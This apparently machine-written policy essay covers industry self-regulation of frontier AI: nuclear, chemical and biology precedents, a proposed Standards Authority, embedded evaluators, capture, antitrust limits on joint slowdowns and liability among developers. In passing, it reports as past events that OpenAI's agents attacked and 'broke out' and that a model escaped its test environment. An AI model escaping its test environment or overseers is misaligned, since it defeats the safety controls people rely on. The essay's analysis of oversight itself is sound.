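AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO's practice of inspecting plants with engineers from other companies. Electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer could not use what he learned to take the plant's customers. AI developers compete with each other, and engineers lent to inspect a rival's next model would come home knowing a great deal about how to beat it. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for any of the competing developers.

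### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies now had the same problem as the reactor operators. Canadian firms responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They graded their own progress, and for more than a decade the association neither required outside checks nor punished members who did badly.

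Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants must report their releases of certain toxic chemicals, and King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 to compare each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the program. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies could earn the badge just by joining, so it was most useful to those with the worst records, and it didn't require them to change.

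Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, later found a similar result for pollution: members' plants released about 16% more than similar non-member plants. But their companion study found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. This may be because an explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry, while slightly more river pollution mostly harms the people who live nearby.

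If AI developers behave the same way, even a weak self-regulatory body could help against spectacular failures, such as a model that escapes its test environment. It would help less with harms that build up from several unremarkable contributions, like the 40 flaws a month from each company in the hospital case.

The chemical association began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

### Biologists at Asilomar

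In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, and the group feared somebody would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, but kept a ban on the most dangerous ones.

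No one is known to have broken the pause, though Berg's group had no power to punish anyone. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that the pause had a clear purpose and a meeting at the end, and that a scientist who ignored it would have had trouble publishing. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the conference's advice into conditions for its grants.

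There was also little money to be made yet, but within two years a valuable prize had tempted good scientists to break the rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The group then destroyed the material and started again.

| | Who checked | What a member risked by failing | Who could compel | Result |
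|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Visiting teams that included other operators' engineers | Shame before other chief executives, higher premiums | The NRC | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Responsible Care, up to 2001 | The company itself | Very little | Nobody, as far as the codes went | Fewer accidents, but slower progress on pollution |
| The 1974 pause | Other scientists, informally | Reputation | Nobody at first, then the NIH | The pause held |

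The biologists didn't need outside inspection because their pause was short and breaking it would have gained them little. Where companies could save money by doing less, as in the nuclear and chemical industries, there had to be inspections and consequences for those that failed. AI developers have far more to gain by breaking a rule than companies in either industry did, so they probably need stronger inspection than INPO's.

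AI developers also depend less clearly on one another's safety than nuclear operators did. After Three Mile Island, nobody could switch to a safer reactor company. If company A's model causes a scandal, many of A's customers will move to company B, and B may benefit. Only an accident bad enough to bring new laws for the whole industry gives B a selfish reason to care how A behaves. The attack by OpenAI's agents last summer may have come close to being that bad, since it led rivals to talk publicly about common rules.

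### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis had already proposed a self-regulatory body on 14 July. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a body led by the United States that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays to oversee American brokers. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

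Under the plan, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A board of independent technical experts would carry out the reviews, and government laboratories would help design the tests. Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", since large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

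The administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Companies also had a reason to like the idea. In June the government's use of export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two best models for a time, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing body with known tests would at least be more predictable. Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, all praised Hassabis's proposal.

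Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a body with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, a target that had not passed as of early December. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

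| | Hassabis's July plan | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Frontier developers, at first by choice and later by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders |
| Supervisor | The federal government | None |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Not set out |
| Tasks | Test models before release, coordinate a slowdown if necessary | Set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors |
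| Penalties | Eventually, no access to the American market | Not set out |

The entries for the Authority come mostly from *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Both plans are modeled on FINRA, but without a supervising agency or a known penalty, the Authority looks more like early Responsible Care. Its task of certifying auditors could make it stricter if members have to use auditors it has certified and it withdraws certification from lenient ones. But the companies that signed the White House accord have to hire their auditors by 31 December, so unless the Authority opens very soon, they will choose them before it can certify any.

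Hassabis's plan would also do more in the hospital case. If A, B and C all submit their rushed models thirty days before release, the reviewers can see all three at once and add up the 40s. But the body must be willing to do this, because all three may pass if it only judges each model separately. If it counts the total, it can release two models and send the third back for another six weeks of safety work, which brings the total down to 90. It must then decide which company waits, perhaps by lot or by turns, and that company will need a strong reason to obey. A body that publishes standards without testing models would not face this choice, because it would not have the numbers.

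Other organisations are working on parts of the task. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort and said that it did not want to mandate requirements. America's Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that include a yearly independent examination and public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Exchange rules are promising because investors notice when a company breaks them, but a company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list its shares on another.

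### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Standards are of little use if nobody can tell who keeps them. Most outside testing of AI has so far meant giving experts temporary access to a finished model. Britain's institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way to defeat its safeguards, and published the result. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, had a month's access this spring to unreleased models at four companies. Both examples come from Gadinis (2026), *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they reveal little about whether the company skipped half of its own checks or ignored its safety staff.

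An embedded evaluator with the staff-like access that Amodei proposed might find out. In the passage Karpf quotes from Amodei's essay, a team from an organisation such as METR would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and the resulting models. In the hospital case, an evaluator at A would have known within days that management had cut the safety work short. At OpenAI, where people reportedly warned about safety months before the agents broke out, an evaluator might have heard the warnings.

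The proposal leaves open who receives the reports. If they go only to A's managers, the managers can ignore them. Reports to A's directors would be harder to ignore but would still cover only A. An evaluator with teams at A, B and C would know all three numbers and could warn that the total was too high. Its contracts would have to let it combine what its teams learn, specify whom it may warn, and bar any company from suppressing the warning.

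By early December, Anthropic had begun work with outside evaluators and OpenAI had promised to let them in. Google, Meta and xAI have promised the outside assessment described in the accord, but an auditor who occasionally inspects a company's controls may see much less than someone who works there.

Karpf thinks the arrangement will fail without legal backing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit them only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, and the money comes from people deeply invested in Anthropic, Karpf expects the evaluators to hesitate to upset the company. If they earn a fifth of that, he expects the good ones to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. He quotes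 another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

The nuclear industry has a fairly good way of paying for inspections. Operators' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but the NRC hires the inspectors stationed at every operating plant, sets their salaries and moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Industry money is much less dangerous when the company can't choose who receives it. AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigns and rotates evaluators.

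The point about revocable access is harder to answer without a law, though even revocable access has some value. If A expels its evaluators, B and C will notice and can stop holding back before A has built much of a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that kind of early warning makes mutual restraint possible. But the warning doesn't help the patients if B and C respond by racing.

### Capture by the largest companies

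A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, and FINRA's history contains an example. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market properly and was too heavily influenced by the dealers who traded there. The settlement required it to give the public and other outsiders substantial representation in its governance, and people from outside the industry now outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

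FINRA wants to change this. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to allow a smaller board with a narrow industry majority. Not counting the chief executive, the smallest board would have seven industry members and five public ones, and the largest would have ten and nine. FINRA argues that it sold Nasdaq long ago, that industry members bring expertise, and that the SEC would still supervise it. These are respectable arguments, but the SEC would not supervise the Authority. AI companies planning to copy FINRA should also say whether they mean its current board or the proposed one.

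The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers who pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies competed for the banks' business, and many of their ratings were far too generous. The article recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money reach the people who define what "safe" means. This protects the standard, though whoever runs the tests could still be lenient with the companies that pay for the equipment.

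Some critics fear that the large companies would use a strict body against smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails and says, "The dispute is over who writes them". Arguing from the public's side, Graham Steele similarly warns in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) against a system that locks in the advantages of a few companies and their investors.

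Cost alone could do this, even if nobody intended it. Suppose testing and audits cost each developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth. Members could pay according to revenue, and the body could exempt companies whose models are far from the frontier. But it should base the exemption on what a model can do, because in the hospital case attackers find the same 40 flaws with a rushed model regardless of its developer's size.

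The three founding companies could answer Gomez by giving smaller developers and the public real votes before writing the first standard, instead of inviting them to sign a finished one. The founders may reply that a group of three can start quickly, while a larger one would argue for years. That is probably true, but a cartel would give the same reason for keeping others out, so outsiders need to see the rules and the reasons for them.

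### Gadinis's case for a private standard

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks independence from the government matters at least as much as independence from the industry. He writes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could dismiss the head of a new AI regulator at will. Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Gadinis takes this as a fair description of how such a regulator would work.

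Gadinis would build on what companies already do. They publish safety frameworks and reports on each new model, and Microsoft's system for reviewing sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. In one case, Microsoft refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies can't supply a credible outsider to confirm that they followed their own procedures. Gadinis wants a written standard for frontier developers and a corps of auditors to check each company against it. California has begun to register such auditors, but he asks what standard they are supposed to apply.

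His precedent is accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no say in the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards, and the United States has its own board with a similar design.

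This is the most detailed answer to the problem of capture, and it shows that experts can write rules that neither an industry nor a government dictates. But the club reformed because the SEC pushed it. Gadinis's plan therefore needs a government that can force AI companies to give up control but won't take that control itself. The American board is also independent partly because in 2002 Congress required listed companies to fund it.

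The best-known case against private checking also comes from accounting. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In its last full year, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Accounting firms also reviewed one another's work, and Andersen passed a review by Deloitte shortly after Enron went bankrupt. Congress then moved the inspection of auditors from the profession to a board that the SEC appoints.

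Gadinis's example is about writing standards and Karpf's is about checking them, so both can be right. A private board can write a decent standard if its members have independent pay and secure jobs. Auditors who depend on their clients for income are much harder to trust, so someone with public powers probably has to inspect them.

### Who has the authority to decide?

Even honest and competent standard-setters may lack the right to decide how much danger other people should face. Steele begins by asking who gets to decide when and how companies deploy AI models. He accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of the answer but never all of it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes a similar view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* and wants to make sure AI developers' decisions serve the public interest.

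Experts clearly should decide some questions. A vote would not improve a technical estimate of how many flaws attackers will find with three new models. But knowing how to train a model gives nobody special authority to decide whether an earlier release is worth ten more deaths, and the patients have a better claim to a say in that decision than the engineers do.

Most people at Asilomar were scientists, and some of the public objected to what the meeting had left out. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. It appointed a panel of residents from outside the field, who heard from scientists on both sides and let the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The delay did the universities no lasting harm.

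Cambridge could decide for its own residents, but no comparable body can decide for everyone a frontier model affects. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American body funded by the American industry. It also warns that people will not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

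American law creates another difficulty. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces an article on this question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. He thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models, which is a reason to delegate the work. But courts generally let a private organisation help enforce federal law only if a public agency supervises it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

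So a private body that can legally keep a model off the market will need an agency above it, and Gadinis's objection about the president then applies to that agency. A body with no agency above it avoids the objection, but it has only the powers its members grant by contract, and any member can leave. The accounting arrangement makes this trade-off less severe, but doesn't remove it, by letting public regulators choose people but not dictate rules.

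One could reasonably say that the patients can't wait for a perfectly designed governing body. If three companies can prevent 20 deaths by agreeing on a testing standard in January, they should do it even if nobody elected them, because nobody needs democratic permission to be more careful than the law requires. The objection that nobody elected them becomes serious when a private body *allows* a risk and the companies treat its approval as settling the matter, or when they cite the body as a reason for Congress not to act. Duball describes the accord as a decision by the United States to stick to self-regulation, so this is already a concern.

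A new Standards Authority could publish both its estimates and the limits it applied to them. If it announced that the next three releases would together produce 90 flaws a month, and that it had assumed maintainers could repair 100, hospitals could dispute the 100 and legislators could choose a lower limit. The companies would have to share a lot of information about their release plans to make such an estimate, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another.

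## Is it lawful for competitors to agree to slow down?

A company may slow down by itself, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law, even if their reason is safety. The risk depends on what they agree to do. Comparing accident reports is probably lawful, but a shared limit on development speed may not be. Four AI companies are already being sued over such a limit, though they may never have agreed to one.

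### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban most ordinary contracts, since a café that agrees to buy all its milk from one farm restrains trade with other farms. Courts therefore ask whether a restraint is unreasonable, and they have two main ways of deciding.

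Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a plaintiff does not have to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the court will not consider evidence that the companies meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

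Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a court may treat an agreement to pause AI development as a limit on output, and so as illegal per se. But judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when an arrangement is new to them, or when rivals must cooperate for a product to exist at all. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. AI developers could reasonably argue that a safety pause is new to the courts, but they would struggle to argue that their products couldn't exist without one.

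### The engineers' safety defence

A safety pact may also fail under the rule of reason. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would skimp on their designs, and people would die in unsafe buildings.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that this choice "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous in its field should ask Congress for an exemption.

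AI developers would be making almost the same argument as the engineers, that competition makes them cut corners and people get hurt, so they should be allowed to compete less. In the hospital case, a joint delay would save 20 patients, but saving them is not an effect on competition, and they may never have bought anything from an AI company. A court could therefore accept everything the developers say about the danger and still rule against the pact.

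The Court was, however, willing to consider a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, because honest bidding helps competition. By the same reasoning, AI developers could agree not to advertise a model as "safety-tested" unless it had passed certain tests. A company could still sell an untested model without that label.

Developers could also argue that a common safety test improves the product, since customers who trust the test may buy more AI. A court should at least hear this argument, because it is about competition. The argument is stronger for a test than for a limit on the pace of development, which would deny customers a better model even if that model had passed every test.

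People have good reason to distrust rivals who slow a technology down together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, alleging that they had agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as a cooperative effort to clean the air. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to agree on how little safety work each will do.

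### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

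The plaintiffs' only claim is under section 1. They allege that Amodei proposed a joint slowdown on 12 September and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted it (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs take all their facts from press reports and executives' public statements. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or witness, which plaintiffs in a price-fixing case usually need because the companies met in secret.

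They even argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows they meant to go ahead anyway. This inference seems harsh, and if a court accepts it, other companies will learn not to ask for permission.

The plaintiffs claim that they will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month for a service that is worth $2 a month less than it would have been with competition. Over a year, they would lose $240 million in total. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $720 million.

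The amount of damages would be hard to prove, because someone would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the slowdown. A model with more safety work might also be worth more to a subscriber. The plaintiffs also concede that no slowdown had affected the products when they sued. This weakens their claim for damages more than their request for an injunction, because a court can forbid an agreement that only threatens harm.

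### Individual accountability or collective restraint

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs support any company's independent decision to slow down for safety. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a "shortcut" that substitutes "collective restraint for individual accountability".

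This objection has some force in the original hospital case. Each of the three companies could have prevented the deaths by finishing its own safety work. If each had expected to be held responsible for skipping that work, they might not have needed a pact. A pact could also have given them an excuse, since a company that waited only as long as the others could say it had met the industry's standard.

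The objection is much weaker in the good-faith version, where holding each company to account for its own model would not reveal the total. The plaintiffs could reply that a regulator should calculate the total and decide which companies wait, which is a good answer if there is a regulator willing to do so.

All four companies had received the complaint by 3 October, but none had yet responded in court. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The court set the first case conference for 23 December.

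Their strongest defence is probably that they never made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than that rivals behaved alike. Four executives can all believe that AI should slow down without promising one another anything. The specific step Altman accepted, admitting outside evaluators, doesn't slow a company down. In late November, Google DeepMind was still publicising how fast its models were improving, which also helps the defence. Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which might look like evidence of an agreement, as its own decision and did not make it depend on anyone else.

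The companies can also rely on their right to petition the government. Since *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned together against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that rivals may jointly ask for a law even if it would reduce competition. This should protect the July statement, because it only asked the government to act, but it would not protect a private deal the companies made while they waited.

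### From incident reports to speed limits

Felstead thinks most joint safety work is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The table applies his analysis to five things AI developers might do together.

| Joint act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Low | Companies learn about dangers, and each still decides what to do |
| Use common tests | Low | Each company still chooses what to release and when |
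| Adopt common standards | Low to moderate | A standard can shut out a rival or become a ban on selling |
| Observe a common waiting period | High | Every member keeps a product off the market |
| Limit the speed of progress | Highest | Members stop competing on how fast their models improve |

Details can change these ratings. An incident report that describes how an agent escaped from a test environment is fairly safe. If it also includes the model's March launch date and price, a rival can use it to plan its own release. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models that were already public. Felstead would like deeper cooperation but notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might work out commercial secrets from it.

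Standards are risky when a competitor controls them. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for a letter suggesting that a new boiler safety device was dangerous. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who sat on the society's committee, had helped write the letter. Three of the largest developers are founding the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so outsiders should decide whether a smaller rival's model meets its standards.

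To compare ways of waiting together, Felstead uses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions:

- *Each company decides for itself.* Public pressure may lead several to pause, but they promise one another nothing. The legal risk is small.
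- *The companies sign a contract to pause.* The risk is considerable, because this looks like an ordinary limit on output.
- *Each company signs separately with the same auditor.* Each promises to pause if the auditor reports that anybody's model has failed. One company's failed test still holds back another company's product, so a court may see a single agreement behind the separate contracts. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
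- *The law requires the pause.* Companies that obey do not violate antitrust law.

Companies A, B and C could find out fairly safely whether their expected flaws would total more than the maintainers could repair. Each would give an independent evaluator its expected number of flaws and its release date. The evaluator would announce only whether the total was too high, so no company would learn another's plans. Each would then decide alone whether to wait. But all three might wait when one was enough, or none might wait because each hoped another would.

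A public offer would solve that problem, but it is legally risky. If A announces, "We will take twelve weeks if one other company does," and B accepts, they have an agreement. Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A would be safer proposing a twelve-week rule to the government and taking the twelve weeks itself in the meantime.

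OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence has a similar defect. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it also promised to assist the rival, and the two would presumably have to agree on how to do that. The promise might therefore become unlawful when OpenAI tried to keep it.

### Permission in the United States

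The quickest way for companies to reduce the uncertainty is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department either says whether it intends to sue or declines to say. In 2020 the department used such a letter to let Eli Lilly and several rival drug companies share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19, but not exchange prices.

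As of November 2025, Felstead knew of no frontier developer that had asked for a letter about safety work. He suspects developers fear the third answer, which would leave them no safer and might prompt an investigation. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions, and it does not stop private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* from suing.

Two existing laws offer more protection, but only for some kinds of cooperation. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason and lets companies avoid triple damages if they notify the government in advance. The act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. It excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it probably would not cover a shared waiting period. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that are transparent,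 time-limited, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. The exemption fits the hospital case well because software flaws are cyber threats. But Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so companies can't treat it as permanent. Felstead supports a similar exemption, drafted by the Law Reform Institute, an American group, for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Like the 2015 act, it would do more to protect incident reports than agreements to slow down.

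The government can also organise the cooperation. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to consult companies about voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and it gives companies that follow such an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that one less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Participants must also keep records of their meetings.

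These formalities matter because an official's informal approval does not protect competitors from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that they would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it. The president's approval therefore may not protect everything the signatories of the White House accord agree on at their regular meetings.

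### Article 101(3) in Europe

The European Union's main treaty on how it works contains a similar ban, in Article 101(1), and specifically forbids agreements that limit "technical development". But Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
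3. It restricts the companies no more than necessary.
4. It leaves them competing for a substantial part of the market.

An agreement among European washing machine manufacturers is an encouraging precedent. Manufacturers with more than 90% of the market agreed to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission exempted the agreement, partly because it estimated that the environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and everything else.

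A case about cars is less encouraging. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement.

A minimum safety test for AI would resemble the washing machine agreement, since the worst products would disappear while competition continued above the minimum. A speed limit would at first look more like the car agreement, because it would hold back even the best developers. But the car makers held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back one that may endanger it. They could make that argument under Article 101(3), but *Professional Engineers* largely rules it out in the United States.

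The companies would still have to show that consumers benefit. The Commission's current guidelines count benefits to society when the people who receive them largely overlap with the product's customers. This overlap may be easier to show for AI than for most products, since AI customers also use hospitals and would also die in a catastrophe. The third condition is harder to meet, because the companies would have to prove that separate decisions to wait, or milder rules, would not have been enough.

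Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for an exemption under EU competition law. If they judge wrongly, the European Commission can fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### Does the industry need a waiver?

Amodei wants the American government to take part in talks between developers or "at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption".

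Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were discussing different steps. Altman accepted admitting outside evaluators, which needs nobody's permission. Amodei also wants common limits on progress, which are in the riskiest row of the table.

The case for a waiver is strongest for those limits. *Professional Engineers* prevents companies from defending a pact simply by showing that competition is dangerous, and a letter from the Justice Department would not protect them from private lawsuits. Uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company. If losing a case would cost $720 million, as in the example above, even a one-in-ten chance of losing has an expected cost of $72 million, and waiting brings in no revenue to offset it.

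Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. Most of the cooperation developers say they want is probably lawful already, so a company can blame antitrust law when it never tried to cooperate. An exemption can also remain in force long after the reason for it is gone. Congress gave insurers a broad one in 1945 and did not withdraw it for health insurance until 2021.

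But calling the request a ruse does not make it lawful for competitors to agree to wait. If waiting together is sometimes the only way to prevent a disaster, someone has to authorise it, and the *Buist* plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for that authorisation.

Much depends on how narrow the waiver is. In the hospital case, Congress could let developers give an independent evaluator their release dates and expected numbers of flaws, and agree to wait up to twelve weeks if the total exceeded what the maintainers could repair. It could forbid discussion of prices, wages or customers, require the companies to publish the reason for each delay, and have the waiver expire after two years unless renewed. The Law Reform Institute's proposed exemption would also let the government go to court to stop abuse. A company that wanted only to make its models safer would lose little by accepting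 these terms.

Even a well-designed waiver only permits companies to wait. It cannot make Meta join, and the companies that do join still have a reason to cheat, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait the same twelve weeks would apply to unwilling companies too, and no company would need a waiver to obey it. President Trump has rejected calls for such regulation, which is the best argument for a waiver as a temporary measure.

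Without either, antitrust law is a fair excuse for company A not to sign a pact with B and C. It is no excuse for A to rush its own release, and a poor excuse for not asking the Justice Department what A may do.

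## Who pays when several developers contributed to one harm?

If companies A, B and C rush their models and a disaster follows, the victims will care more about who can pay than about each company's moral share of the blame. Courts have long had to divide damages among several wrongdoers, and often one of them has no money.

### A $10 billion loss and a bankrupt company

Suppose a court finds that three developers carelessly caused a loss of $10 billion. A bears 50% of the fault, B 30% and C 20%, but C is bankrupt. The table shows what each pays, in billions of dollars.

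| | Each pays only its own part | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6.25 |
| B | 3 | 3.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Victims' unpaid loss | 2 | 0 |

If each company owes only its own part, the victims never get C's $2 billion. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole $10 billion from any one of the three, and would probably choose A. A could then recover B's part from B, and the two would usually split C's part in proportion to their own fault, 5 to 3. That adds $1.25 billion to A's bill and $0.75 billion to B's. If B went bankrupt too, A would have to pay the full $10 billion.

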